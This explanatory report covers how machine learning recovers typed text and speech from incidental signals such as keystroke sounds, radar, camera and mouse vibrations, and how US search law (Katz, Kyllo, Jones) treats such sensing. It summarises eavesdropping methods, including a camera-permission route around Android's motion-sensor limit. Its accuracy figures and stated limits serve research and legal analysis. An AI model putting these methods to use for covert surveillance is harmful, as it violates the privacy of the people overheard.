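# AI inference from incidental physical signals and the legal tests of privacy

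## What does AI infer from incidental signals, and what does privacy law ask?

Almost everything people do leaves a physical trace. Speech makes a window pane vibrate, typing makes clicking sounds, walking across a room disturbs the Wi-Fi signal in it, and boiling a kettle raises the household's electricity use. An *incidental signal* is a trace like these, left without any intent to communicate. Engineers call a route by which such signals leak information a *side channel*. Machine learning has made many side channels readable. In the United States, whether police need a warrant to read them depends largely on whether the sensing technology is in general public use and whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

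When someone takes notes on a laptop during a video call with the built-in microphone on, the other participants receive the sound of the keys. In *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026) joined calls as ordinary participants, recorded the audio and reconstructed the typed English from the clicks. After 200 to 250 keystrokes, or a few lines of an email, the result usually scored about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They did not tamper with the laptop's software and had no recording of that keyboard with known text. However, they switched off the meeting software's noise suppression, which can greatly weaken keystroke sounds.

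### How the inference works

Pressing a key makes the switch, the keycap and the laptop's case vibrate, and keys in different parts of the keyboard sound slightly different. A microphone measures the resulting changes in air pressure, in this case 44,100 times a second. Software finds the bursts of energy that mark keystrokes and cuts out a little under a fifth of a second around each one. Most of that slice is useless, so the software reduces it to *features*, a list of numbers that summarise the sound. Okada and colleagues start with 902 numbers for each click, most of which describe how its energy spreads across low and high pitches, and compress them to five.

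An *inference model*, a trained model that maps a measured signal to a hidden fact, then identifies keys from the features. The mapping is very uncertain at first. The software sorts similar clicks into 15 to 25 groups and gives each group a probability of being an *e*, a *t*, a comma and so on. Working out the text is then close to solving a substitution cipher, and the software relies heavily on knowledge of English to do it. That knowledge comes from a *language model prior*, a model's estimate of which text is likely, which helps identify keys when the signal is too weak to do so alone.

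Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DECKER*, a related system for keyboards, write the combination as a score for every candidate text *Y*:

score(*Y*) = Σ log P(*yₜ* | *xₜ*) + λ · log P_LM(*Y*)

The first term adds up how well each proposed key *yₜ* fits the sound *xₜ*. The second measures how probable the whole text is as language, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The program searches for the text with the highest total score. Suppose the third keystroke sounds slightly more like *r* than its neighbour *e*. The acoustic term is then slightly higher for "thr meeting", but the language term is much higher for "the meeting", so "the meeting" gets the higher total.

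A language model helps recover typed text from sound only as far as the text is predictable. Maurya and colleagues found that using a language model raised the recovery rate by 8 to 12 percentage points for passwords that followed human habits, but by at most 2 or 3 points for random ones. Part of the output therefore comes from the model's predictions rather than the recording. Because the model can turn a wrong guess into fluent English as easily as a right one, the fluency of a reconstructed sentence is poor evidence that anyone typed it.

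Every technique in this family follows the same steps. An activity disturbs something physical, a sensor measures the disturbance, software cleans the measurement and reduces it to features, a model maps the features to an answer, and prior knowledge narrows the possibilities. With Wi-Fi, the disturbance is in the radio waves, and the answer may be that someone is at home. Besides knowledge of language, it can be useful to build in facts about the physical world, such as that people do not vanish from the middle of a room.

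### What machine learning changed

People have spied on machines by their sound since at least the 1950s, when British agents listened to cipher machines in the Egyptian embassy, according to *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023). Such spying can now work with poorer signals, worse sensors and less skilled operators.

In the cleanest test of what the signal contains, Okada and colleagues gave identical features from 150 keystrokes to their own system and to an older statistical decoder, then had a modern language model correct the older decoder's output. Even with that correction, the older method scored 0.397, while the new one scored 0.941. The clicks contained information that the older method missed, so earlier estimates of the danger partly reflected weak decoding.

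A phone beside the laptop or the laptop's own microphone is enough to infer what someone types. The expertise needed has also fallen, though this is easier to overstate. Harrison and colleagues built their classifier with free software, and Maurya and colleagues ran theirs on an ordinary Apple laptop at about 430 keystrokes a second. But Okada and colleagues trained their character model on a machine with eight professional graphics processors, checked the detected keystrokes by eye, and identified one press of the space bar by ear to give the software a reference point. Building such a system still takes specialists, but running a finished one takes much less expertise, which affects how quickly a technique can spread.

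### What an accuracy figure means

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Harrison and colleagues reported 95 per cent accuracy for single keys recorded by a phone, or nine mistakes in 180 test presses. Guessing among their 36 keys would have been right less than 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy per key, a 50-character sentence has about an 8 per cent chance of containing no errors, if errors are independent. Work on whole texts therefore tends to use a score like the one Okada and colleagues report, which divides the number of single-character corrections needed by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one.

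Yes-or-no inferences can mislead in a different way. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the thing it looks for is there, and police point it at 1,000 homes, ten of which contain that thing. It will flag nine or ten of those ten homes and about 50 of the other 990, so roughly five in six alarms are false. A judge told only that the detector is "95 per cent accurate" would badly overestimate the chance that any one alarm is correct.

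An eavesdropper also needs a way to train the model. Harrison and colleagues used *labelled data*, which are recordings for which the true answer is known. They made theirs by pressing each key 25 times in a row on one MacBook, and they tested the model on other presses from the same sessions. An eavesdropper in a café can't ask the target to press keys this way. The eavesdropper could instead train the model on other people's keyboards, though the result may not transfer, or do without labels from the target, as Okada and colleagues did, and rely more on patterns in the language.

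Models that identify keystrokes by sound are difficult to transfer to new keyboards. In *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026), Maurya and colleagues recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards and tested four standard models. The models scored between 88 and 95 per cent on keyboards included in their training, but between 48 and 58 per cent on new ones. The paper attributes the drop to the models relying on effects specific to each device and recording, such as the resonance of the case and the position of the microphone, rather than on differences between the keys. Training designed to remove these effects raised the score on new keyboards to 81 per cent. *RadKey* (2026), which reviews two decades of microphone work before turning to radio, also reports that performance often drops across keyboards, users and surroundings.

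Even the better results come from controlled conditions. Okada and colleagues' typists entered set passages, and most of the recordings came from a quiet room. A laboratory figure is good evidence that the signal contains the information, but it is usually an optimistic estimate of how often an investigator with one noisy recording and no answer key would recover it.

### What counts as a search

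The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, is the main constitutional limit on American police use of such methods. It protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It also requires every warrant to be based on "probable cause" and to describe the place to search and the people or things to seize.

The Fourth Amendment does not define "search." If a court decides that some piece of police work was not a search, the Amendment does not apply to it, and officers needed neither a warrant nor any suspicion. If it was a search, they normally needed a warrant from a judge. To get one, they had to show probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe that evidence of a crime would turn up in the place they named. If officers search without a required warrant, a court may exclude the evidence from trial.

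Courts do not always exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a report for Congress, describes the good-faith exception, which lets courts admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved defective. In 2024, a federal appeals court held a warrant for phone-location data unconstitutional but still let the prosecution use the evidence.

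The Fourth Amendment limits only the government. A landlord or spouse who decodes someone's typing does not violate it, though they may break a statute.

### The phone booth and the test that came out of it

For most of the twentieth century, American courts looked for a physical intrusion when deciding whether police had conducted a search. In *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025), the Stanford law professor Orin Kerr traces this rule through a series of eavesdropping cases, one of which resembles an early side-channel attack. In 1958, police in Washington listened to a gambling ring from the empty house next door. They pushed a microphone with a long metal rod through a crack in the shared wall until it touched a heating duct that carried conversations from the gamblers' house. The rod crossed the property line by a fraction of an inch. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme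 Court held that this was a search because the rod had entered the house. Nineteen years earlier, it had found no search where agents only held a listening device against their side of a wall.

*Katz v. United States* (1967) removed the requirement of physical intrusion for a Fourth Amendment search. Charles Katz placed bets from a public telephone booth, and FBI agents recorded what he said with a microphone taped to the outside. The lower court ruled for the government because nothing had entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed, writing that the device's not having penetrated the wall could have "no constitutional significance".

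The majority offered little to replace the old rule. Later courts took theirs from a concurring opinion by Justice John Harlan, which the National Constitution Center reproduces. Harlan required that the person have shown an actual expectation of privacy and that the expectation be "one that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". Things that a person exposes to the "plain view" of outsiders get no protection. This is the Katz test, or *reasonable expectation of privacy* test. According to Kerr, the first requirement has little effect in practice, and courts decide on the second. That probably helps typists, because few could show that they had ever thought about the noise of their keys. Harrison and colleagues observe that people hide the screen when they enter a password but do almost nothing about the noise.

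*United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a tracking device on a car, revived the older intrusion test, which now exists alongside the *Katz* test of privacy expectations. Kerr reads a 2015 decision as settling that attaching a device to the surface of protected property is enough for an intrusion. If so, police who fix a contact microphone to the outer wall of a suspect's house are conducting a search, whatever the suspect's expectations of privacy. A microphone a foot from the wall touches nothing, so its use could be a search only under *Katz*. Most of the sensing relevant here also works without contact. In Kerr's terms, technology has separated where the monitoring takes place from what it collects. A rule about where officers may stand used to determine what they could collect as well, but it no longer does.

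Police may also get a signal from someone else, such as the company that carried a call. Under the *third-party doctrine*, the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to others. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979, but has declined to extend it to phone-location records, most recently in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

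### Tests that depend on the present

Under Katz, a judge has to say which expectations of privacy society accepts as reasonable. That depends partly on what people know others can do, and this knowledge goes out of date. An early paper on keyboard sounds advised readers to check the room for microphones before typing anything private. Harrison and colleagues point out that by 2023, following that advice would have meant removing phones, watches, laptops, webcams and smart speakers.

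The other test depends more explicitly on present facts. Under *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a case about a thermal imager aimed at a house, the home's protection against a sensing device may depend on whether the device is "in general public use". For typing, it is unclear whether this applies to the microphone or to the model that interprets the recording. Microphones are everywhere, but models that turn the sound of keystrokes into sentences are still mostly held by researchers.

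Someone typing in a café today can fairly assume that a stranger at the next table hears only clicks. If a free phone app turned those clicks into text, and everyone knew it, that assumption would be naive and the device would be common. A court that applied either test literally could then find that police who used the app had not conducted a search, even though the content of the typist's messages would be just as private as before.

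Judges can resist that result by treating "reasonable" as a judgment about what people ought to be able to keep to themselves. Justice Elena Kagan leaned toward this approach in *Chatrie*, writing, as CyberScoop reported, that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could withhold from the government. But a court that takes this approach must base its judgment on something other than current habits and technology. Kerr concludes that once searches can happen without physical intrusion, "some theory is needed", and that finding the right one is complicated.

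## How is speech recovered from vibration, light and radar?

Speech makes the air pressure in a room rise and fall hundreds or thousands of times a second. This moves objects such as windows, light bulbs and crisp packets back and forth, typically by a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) or less. Anyone who can measure that movement from outside can pick up speech without placing a microphone in the room. But the measured signal is faint and lacks much of the voice, so the software that turns it into listenable speech has to estimate some of what is missing.

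### Why a crisp packet works better than a table

An object in the path of a sound behaves roughly like a weight on a spring with some friction. If the sound pushes with force *F₀* at angular frequency *ω*, which is 2π times the number of cycles per second, the size of the movement is

X(ω) = F₀ / √((k − mω²)² + (cω)²)

Here *k* is the object's stiffness, *m* its mass and *c* its damping, the friction that drains energy from the movement. In *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this equation to choose what to aim their radar at.

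At low pitches, stiffness k limits the movement to about F₀/k, so a stiff object hardly moves. At high pitches, mass m limits it to about F₀/(mω²), so a heavy object hardly moves, and even a light object's movement falls to a quarter each time the pitch doubles. Near the natural frequency √(k/m), the effects of stiffness and mass cancel and the movement peaks. A solid table is too stiff and heavy to move much at any pitch, but a thin film can follow a voice quite well.

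The loss at high frequencies damages speech most. Most of a voice's energy lies below 1,000 cycles a second (1 kHz), but the consonants that distinguish many words, such as *k*, *p*, *s* and *t*, are concentrated around 2 kHz. Listeners need little above 4 kHz. Han and colleagues therefore chose an object that still responds at a few kilohertz: aluminium-coated plastic film, which is common in snack bags and space blankets. It has a third of the mass of the tinfoil used in earlier experiments, and it reflects radar well.

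### How radar measures a micrometre

*Millimetre-wave radar* sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and compares the reflection with what it sent. The useful quantity is the phase, the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. If the object moves away by Δd, the wave travels 2Δd further, because it goes there and back. Each extra wavelength λ adds one full cycle, or 2π radians, so the phase changes by

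Δφ = 4πΔd/λ

At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so a movement of 1 µm shifts the phase by 4π × 0.001/5, or about 0.0025 radian, which is one part in 2,500 of a full cycle. The same movement would shift the phase of a 30 cm radio wave one-sixtieth as much, which is why researchers favour short waves in eavesdropping experiments.

One phase reading gives a position, and thousands of readings a second trace the vibration. Capturing a tone takes at least two readings per cycle, so Han and colleagues could capture sounds up to 4 kHz with 8,000 readings a second. Doubling the rate made their results worse because each radar pulse had to be shorter and measured distance less precisely.

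The radar also has to isolate one object. It sweeps its frequency during each pulse, which lets software sort the reflections by distance and track the crisp packet instead of the wall behind it. Reflections from objects at similar distances still mix. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks What from Afar* that the usual way of subtracting background reflections fails during speech, because the voice slightly disturbs the supposedly static objects too. They used the silences between utterances to correct for this.

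### Cameras, light bulbs and phones

In the first well-known demonstration, *The visual microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) pointed a high-speed camera at everyday objects, such as a glass of water and a potted plant, and partly recovered nearby sounds from the objects' tiny movements in the footage. They reproduced "Mary Had a Little Lamb" from an empty crisp packet. The packet's surface moved by only tenths of a micrometre, according to Discover. Pocket-lint's *Microsoft and MIT researchers recover speech from potato chip bag* reported that in one test the camera was 15 feet away behind soundproof glass. Davis and colleagues also recovered sound with ordinary consumer cameras, whose sensors record a frame row by row, so that each row captures the object at a slightly different moment.

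Ben Nassi and colleagues made Lamphone public in 2020 and published it at a security conference in 2022. It replaced the camera with a light sensor aimed at a bulb. Sound makes the bulb vibrate, and the light reaching the sensor flickers as it does. Han and colleagues give Lamphone's range as up to 35 metres. Light-based methods reach further than the radar experiments described below, but a curtain blocks them.

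Other research uses sensors already in people's phones, namely gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. When the phone's loudspeaker plays a voice, the case shakes and the sensors detect the vibration. Gyrophone, a 2014 system, reached an accuracy of 26 per cent from 200 gyroscope readings a second. By 2020, AccelEve could recognise digits and keywords from accelerometer readings. In 2023, ISpyU transcribed sentences, but only after training on many hours of recordings from the target phone.

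Simulation can now largely replace labelled data from the target. In *From Profiling to Parameterization*, Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) simulated how a wide range of phone cases and accelerometers would distort ordinary speech, and trained a recogniser on the simulations alone. On real phones not used in training, it identified 46 per cent of words correctly on average and 68 per cent at best.

Android phones limit most apps to 200 motion readings a second, partly to prevent this kind of eavesdropping. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a later paper by the same team, describes a way round the limit. A phone's camera uses the gyroscope to steady the picture, and on 26 of 50 tested models, an app with camera permission could get the gyroscope's readings at more than 200 a second. Six recent models supplied 800 to 1,000 readings a second. Four of those six have system-wide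 switches for the microphone and camera, but turning either off did not stop the readings.

On the six fastest phones, a recogniser trained only on simulations got 52 per cent of words right. An older method, trained on 24 hours of recordings from one phone, got 26 per cent right on the others. In most of those tests, the phone lay on a table at full volume. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent with the phone in someone's hand, to 19 per cent at 60 per cent volume, and to 2 per cent when readings were limited to 200 a second or fewer. The technique recovers only what the phone's loudspeaker plays, such as the other side of a speakerphone call, because people talking in the room barely shake the case.

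### Radar through glass

Han and colleagues' system, mmSpeech, works from outside the device and needs no software on it. They played 2,400 clips of read speech by 47 people through a small loudspeaker at 75 decibels. The film was half a metre from the loudspeaker, and a commercial radar was 1.5 metres from the film. A neural network then turned the radar signal into audio.

The main measure, STOI, compares recovered audio with the original and predicts how intelligible it will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw vibration scored 0.43 and the reconstruction 0.80. The test sentences were new to the network, but it had trained on other clips of the same voices. With seven new speakers, other measures of sound quality fell only slightly.

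An STOI of 0.80 does not mean that a listener understands 80 per cent of the words. When Han and colleagues ran a standard speech recogniser on the reconstructions, it got 70 per cent of words wrong, compared with 7 per cent on the original clips. Retraining part of the recogniser on reconstructed speech cut the error rate to 34 per cent. At that rate, a reader could follow the subject of a conversation from the transcript but often could not be sure whether someone had agreed to something.

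The "through-wall" tests used a sheet of glass, an acrylic plate and a piece of cardboard as barriers, and STOI behind them was 0.69, 0.64 and 0.76 respectively. Han and colleagues did not test brick or plasterboard, and they acknowledge that heavy or absorbent walls may block the method. Without a barrier, speech quality stayed steady up to about 3 metres and declined slightly at 4.5. It dropped sharply when the radar was pointed at the film from 45 degrees to the side, and also when the sound fell to 55 decibels in a room with 45 decibels of background noise.

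A loudspeaker is a fair substitute for a video meeting, where remote participants' voices come out of one, but a weaker substitute for people talking in person, who turn their heads and lower their voices. The film is a bigger restriction, since someone has to put it in the room beforehand. If police enter a home to do that, the physical-intrusion test probably decides the case. If they can instead use a snack bag the occupants left on the table, there is no entry, and the case depends on *Katz*.

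Some radar systems can recover speech without a planted object. In *mmWave-Whisper*, Basak, Padarthi and Gowda (2024) aimed a radar at a phone's vibrating earpiece and transcribed full sentences with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. However, this method recovers only what the person at the other end of the call says.

### Conversations in a room

Wang and colleagues studied the harder problem of several people talking face to face, and tried to work out who was speaking as well as what they said. They put their radar outside a soundproof room with a double-pane window and aimed it at three sheets of tinfoil on a table inside, a little over a metre away.

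The system tells speakers apart by where they sit. A person on the left shakes the left-hand sheet more than the right-hand one, and each seat produces its own pattern across the three sheets. Software groups utterances with similar patterns, without needing a sample of anyone's voice. It assigned about 99 per cent of utterances to the right speaker. Median accuracy fell with five speakers shoulder to shoulder, but stayed above 80 per cent in varied layouts. The method does not reveal who the speakers are, and it would presumably mislabel two people who swapped chairs.

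Word recovery was more limited. A separate model identified spoken digits from the radar signal with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Recognising one of ten known words is much easier than transcribing a meeting. The benefit of combining signals from several objects also decreased with distance, and for some objects it was negligible beyond 2.5 metres.

Most of these tests used a loudspeaker, moved between seats, in place of people. In the live test, three volunteers said digits beside tinfoil. Another test replaced the tinfoil with paper bags and a cardboard box but again used the loudspeaker. Speaker separation remained at 95 per cent or better in each case. No test involved people conversing naturally beside ordinary objects, the situation the study's title describes.

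### The mouse on the desk

An optical mouse measures its movement by photographing the surface beneath it thousands of times a second. One gaming mouse, set to 20,000 dots per inch, can report movements as small as about 1.3 µm, which is close to the scale of the vibrations a loud voice produces in a thin surface. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary software, such as a game, can collect these movement reports and that a neural network can turn them into speech.

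The raw data are poor. A mouse sends nothing when it detects no movement, so the record has many gaps, and most reports show movement of only one or two steps. Fakih and colleagues filled the gaps by interpolation, filtered out the sensor's typical noise, and then applied a neural network trained on pairs of mouse recordings and clean audio. A classifier identified 62 per cent of spoken digits from the network's output, compared with 99 per cent from the original audio.

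These mice sat on a thin plastic membrane over an opening above a loudspeaker playing at 80 decibels, not on a desk. At 60 decibels, the quiet end of the paper's range for office and home conversation, accuracy fell to 20 per cent, only twice what guessing would achieve. Replacing the plastic with cardboard cut accuracy to 23 per cent at 80 decibels. Moving the mouse disrupts the signal, and so would a soft mouse pad. Fakih and colleagues call their figures an upper bound. The experiment seems to show that the sensor can register speech, but there is little evidence yet that it would do so in an office.

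### Speech that nobody said

All these systems lose information before any software processes the signal. High pitches barely move the object. When a sensor takes too few readings a second, high tones also appear as lower ones, so different sounds can leave identical traces, and no processing can determine from the trace alone which sound produced it. A network that outputs one of them anyway is relying on what speech usually sounds like, much as the keystroke decoders rely on what English usually looks like.

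The first part of the mmSpeech network removes noise from the spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. The second part restores missing frequencies and produces the audio. During training, another network tries to distinguish this audio from real recordings, and the mmSpeech network learns to make that difficult. This rewards realistic audio, which may not match the original speech.

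Han and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the noise removal, STOI, a measure of intelligibility, fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Without the network that checks for realism, it fell only to 0.79, but the voice sounded noticeably more mechanical. Twenty volunteers rated the finished audio 4.14 out of 5 for quality, but a standard speech recogniser still got most of the words wrong.

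Engineers who clean up noisy recordings call invented content *hallucination*. *AuraSE* (2026) describes how a generative model can produce fluent audio while changing words, adding sounds, dropping quiet speech or altering the speaker's voice. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) reports that this happens especially when the input is badly degraded or ambiguous. Speech recovered from the vibrations of a crisp packet fits that description.

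How good cleaned-up speech sounds is an unreliable guide to whether its words are correct. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for speech-cleaning software in which listeners rated the entries and a speech recogniser transcribed the output. The purely generative system that listeners liked best was among the least accurate, with 68 per cent of characters correct, compared with 73 per cent for the uncleaned recordings. Part of that gap may come from language, since listeners rated only English, while the recogniser's score also covered five other languages, including Japanese, on which this system did markedly worse.

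There is less direct evidence for speech recovered from vibration. Han and colleagues report an overall error rate, which does not separate invented words from missing or misheard ones. The best figures come from the phone-camera experiment, where Ji and colleagues gave their rough transcripts to a language model and asked for a coherent sentence. Word accuracy rose from 52 to 60 per cent. The model corrected 27 per cent of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, that the recogniser had got wrong, but introduced errors in about 7 per cent of those the recogniser had got right. The finished transcripts read as normal English, although nearly half their content words were still wrong or missing.

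Even before that clean-up, the recogniser had turned "ill be glad to try sir he replied" into "i ll be glad to sty sir she replied". Readers can see that "sty" is a mistake, but nothing in the sentence suggests that "she" is also wrong. In a criminal case, it could matter a great deal who agreed to something.

Better design can reduce the risk. *PASE* (2025) distinguishes invented words from changes to the voice, and counters invented words by tying the output to the speech sounds that a pre-trained model detects in the noisy original. This helps only to the extent that the original still contains those sounds. Investigators could also run a generative model several times, since *AuraSE* notes that such models start from random values and are sensitive to their settings, although research usually reports a single setting. A word that changes between runs has weak support in the signal, but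 even a consistent word may be a guess that the model repeats.

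## How are typing and screen text recovered from sound and radio?

A keystroke carries much less information than a spoken word because all the keys on a keyboard sound nearly alike. Eavesdroppers therefore need prior knowledge to tell the keys apart, and the kind they need has changed. In 2004, researchers used a hundred labelled clicks of every key on the target's keyboard. By 2026, about a minute of unlabelled typing was enough if the typist was writing ordinary English.

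### Why keys sound different

Asonov and Agrawal, in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004), tested three explanations for why keys sound different, using a desktop keyboard and a small neural network that could tell *k* from *l*. They first removed several neighbouring keys, and the network still worked, so echoes from nearby keys were not the cause. When they swapped the two keys, the network mistook each for the other, so it was recognising the position rather than the key itself. Finally, they cut up the plate under the keys so that each key sat on its own fragment. The network could then no longer tell the two apart, even after retraining. They concluded that the plate acts like a drum, which sounds different depending on where it is struck.

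Laptop keyboards are built differently, but a key's position still seems to matter. Of the nine mistakes that Harrison and colleagues' classifier made on a MacBook, five were for a key next to the correct one. Even a wrong answer can therefore narrow the options for software that corrects the text later.

### Learning from labelled clicks

Asonov and Agrawal's network identified 79 per cent of test clicks from 30 keys. On a second keyboard of the same type, it identified 28 per cent, although the right key was among its top four guesses about half the time. Changing the typist reduced accuracy much less, as long as the training clicks had varied in force.

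In 2023, Harrison and colleagues identified keystrokes with 95 per cent accuracy using only 25 presses per key, recorded by a phone 17 cm from the laptop. They also reported 93 per cent accuracy from a Zoom recording. This is limited evidence for remote eavesdropping, because the experiment did not test the audio that someone else on the call would have received. The call had only one participant, and Zoom saved the recording on the laptop itself.

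The labels can also come from other people's keyboards, but then the model has to ignore the differences between keyboards. A simple classifier could identify the keyboard 94 per cent of the time from the numbers that Maurya and colleagues' model used to represent a click. Adding a filter that removes each keyboard's characteristic resonance cut that figure to 22 per cent. They also trained the model against a second network that was trained to identify the keyboard, and used random filters to imitate keyboards missing from the collection. With these methods, the model reached 81 per cent on new keyboards without any labelled clicks from the target, using a large labelled collection from other people.

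### Using English in place of labels

A listener can infer typed text without recordings labeled with the keys pressed, because some letter sequences are more common in English than others. In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*, Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar (2005) sorted click sounds into 50 groups and then looked for the assignment of letters to groups that produced the most plausible English. Their main tool was a hidden Markov model, which scored a sequence by how often each letter follows the one before. If a click could be *h* or *j* and the previous letter was *t*, *h* is far more likely.

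From a 12-minute recording of 2,514 keystrokes, software using only letter-pair statistics identified 76 per cent of characters correctly. Adding spelling and grammar rules raised that to 87 per cent. The software then trained a new classifier using the words it had corrected least as labelled data, and repeated the process. After three rounds, it identified 96 per cent of characters correctly. The method needed at least five minutes of typing to work well, and for most recordings someone spent 10 to 20 minutes correcting the detected keystrokes by hand.

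Once trained, the classifier identified 92 per cent of the keys without using English to correct its guesses, so Zhuang and colleagues tried it on random passwords made only of letters. It ranked possible passwords by likelihood, and 80 per cent of the ten-letter passwords appeared in its first 75 guesses, out of more than 100 trillion possibilities. Software can therefore recover a random password that a language model could not predict, if it has learned how the keys sound from enough prose typed by the same person on the same keyboard, under the same recording conditions.

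### Correcting the text afterwards

Large language models made it possible to correct much worse transcripts. In *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* (2025), Ayati, Park and colleagues added enough noise to Harrison and colleagues' recordings that only about 85 per cent of characters came out right. At that rate, fewer than half of all five-letter words are fully correct. The transcripts scored 0.08 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many short runs of words match the original. After OpenAI's GPT-4o corrected the typos, they scored 0.92. When about 70 per cent of characters were right, correction raised the score from 0.02 to 0.64.

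However, Ayati and colleagues assembled their test sentences from recordings of single keys, without anyone typing the full sentences, and used artificial noise. The recordings contained no spaces, so the team assumed that the software would detect them as reliably as letters. An earlier paper by largely the same team, *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (Park, Ayati and Cai, 2025), reported similar gains but used the same recordings, so it adds little independent support.

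Correcting the text afterwards also loses information. If the software records only *r*, the language model gets no information that *e* was nearly as likely. Maurya and colleagues avoid this with a combined score that weighs several candidate keys for each click. With GPT-4 as the language model, character accuracy rose from 81 to 93 per cent, and the share of sentences recovered perfectly from 43 to 73 per cent.

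### Letting context settle the letters

Okada and colleagues brought language in earlier still, and without any labelled clicks. Their software groups similar sounds, much as Zhuang and colleagues' did, but keeps several possible letters open for each group. A language model represents each letter *v* as a list of numbers, e(*v*). For a click in group *c*, the software gives the model a blend of those lists:

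h = Σ P(*v* | *c*) · e(*v*)

Here P(*v* | *c*) is the current estimate of the probability that group *c* stands for letter *v*. If a group is 60 per cent likely to be *e* and 40 per cent likely to be *r*, the model receives a mix of the two letters in those proportions.

The model is a small version of BERT, a language model that fills in a blank from the text on both sides. The software blanks out one click at a time, and the model predicts the missing letter from the blends around it. The model does not directly use the sound of the missing click at this step.

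A commercial language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then corrects the whole text. Where it changes a phrase only slightly, the software treats the corrected letters as provisional labels and spreads them to clicks that sound alike. A label can change if similar clicks point to a different letter. The software uses the results to update the probabilities for each group, and runs the whole cycle 50 times.

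For the main test, Okada and colleagues recorded three business-style emails of about 430 characters on each of four laptops, with a phone beside the machine. Their mean score across the 12 recordings was 0.941 after 150 keystrokes, or about nine single-character corrections in text that takes a little under a minute to type at the study's usual speed. They also tried the older hidden Markov decoder, which scored 0.397, and a decoder that matches patterns of repeated clicks to dictionary words, which scored 0.311.

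The comparison is more informative about short recordings than long ones. Zhuang and colleagues designed their method for thousands of keystrokes, and in Okada and colleagues' test the hidden Markov decoder was still improving at 400, where it reached 0.732. The new method's main advantage is that it needs much less typing, but 100 keystrokes were too few. At that length it averaged only 0.442 and results varied widely, presumably because such a short text repeats too few letters to determine the groups reliably.

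Nine errors can also change the meaning of a text even when the score is high. Suppose a reconstruction of a 150-character email changes "Monday" to "Friday" and leaves out the word "not". Fixing it takes seven single-character corrections, so it scores 0.953, better than the average in the test, but it gives the wrong day and reverses the meaning of a sentence.

### From the next desk to the next room

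Okada and colleagues also recorded typing from 3 metres away and through a wall, and in both tests the score usually reached about 0.9 within 150 to 250 keystrokes. But they used a contact microphone, which picks up vibration in whatever it touches. In the 3-metre test it sat on the same desk as the laptop, and in the wall test it was on the far side of a wall near the desk, so neither test shows that a phone across a café could do the same. Asonov and Agrawal recorded through the air from 15 metres with a directional microphone, but only to distinguish two keys.

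In the online-meeting tests, a second participant recorded the call, which Harrison and colleagues had not tested. Scores were about 0.9 on Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom, although one laptop needed more keystrokes on Meet. Okada and colleagues switched off noise suppression, which they justify by saying that some services reserve their better suppression for paying customers.

Background talk was a serious problem in some settings. In tests with one laptop and one text, recorded voices at 60 decibels cut the 3-metre score to below 0.4, regardless of the number of keystrokes. Through the wall, either voices or steady noise at 50 decibels ruined the result. The meeting recording was less affected. With voices at 60 decibels, recovery failed with 200 keystrokes but scored 0.97 with 300.

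Typing speed is another limit because the software has to separate each click from the next. The method assumes at most 300 characters a minute, and the people in these tests typed at a median of about 185. A person also still has to check where the software cuts the recording. Maurya describes a model for call audio that does not need to cut the recording into keystrokes first, which may eventually ease the limit on typing speed.

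The main version handles only lower-case letters, spaces, commas and full stops, so it cannot recover a price or a phone number. An extended version added the Shift and Backspace keys. On a single recording, it found all 23 uses of Backspace, with three false alarms, and the final text scored 0.972. The microphone also records the keystrokes of deleted words, so a listener might recover a sentence that the typist decided not to send.

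### What comes from the sound and what from the model

Okada and colleagues removed parts of their system to measure how much each contributed. From the same 150 keystrokes, the small BERT model alone scored 0.527. Repeated feedback between sound and context raised this to 0.599, and adding Gemini raised it to 0.941. But with 400 keystrokes, the version without Gemini reached 0.883, so a longer recording can partly replace Gemini.

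Software can use knowledge of language in two ways, and the difference matters if the recovered text becomes evidence. It can use that knowledge to learn what each key sounds like, as in Zhuang and colleagues' password experiment, where the sound alone then identified most keys. It can also fill in a letter that the sound leaves uncertain, but the recording is then poor evidence for that letter. Names and dates are probably most at risk of error, because context predicts them less well than ordinary words. Okada and colleagues used test emails that contained simple names, but they report only overall scores, not how often the names were right.

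The sensor can be an ordinary phone or laptop microphone, which also matters legally. Recovering the message takes software with a detailed model of English, so someone at the next table who hears the same clicks cannot read it. This weakens any argument that the typist had exposed the message to everyone within earshot.

### Wi-Fi and screens

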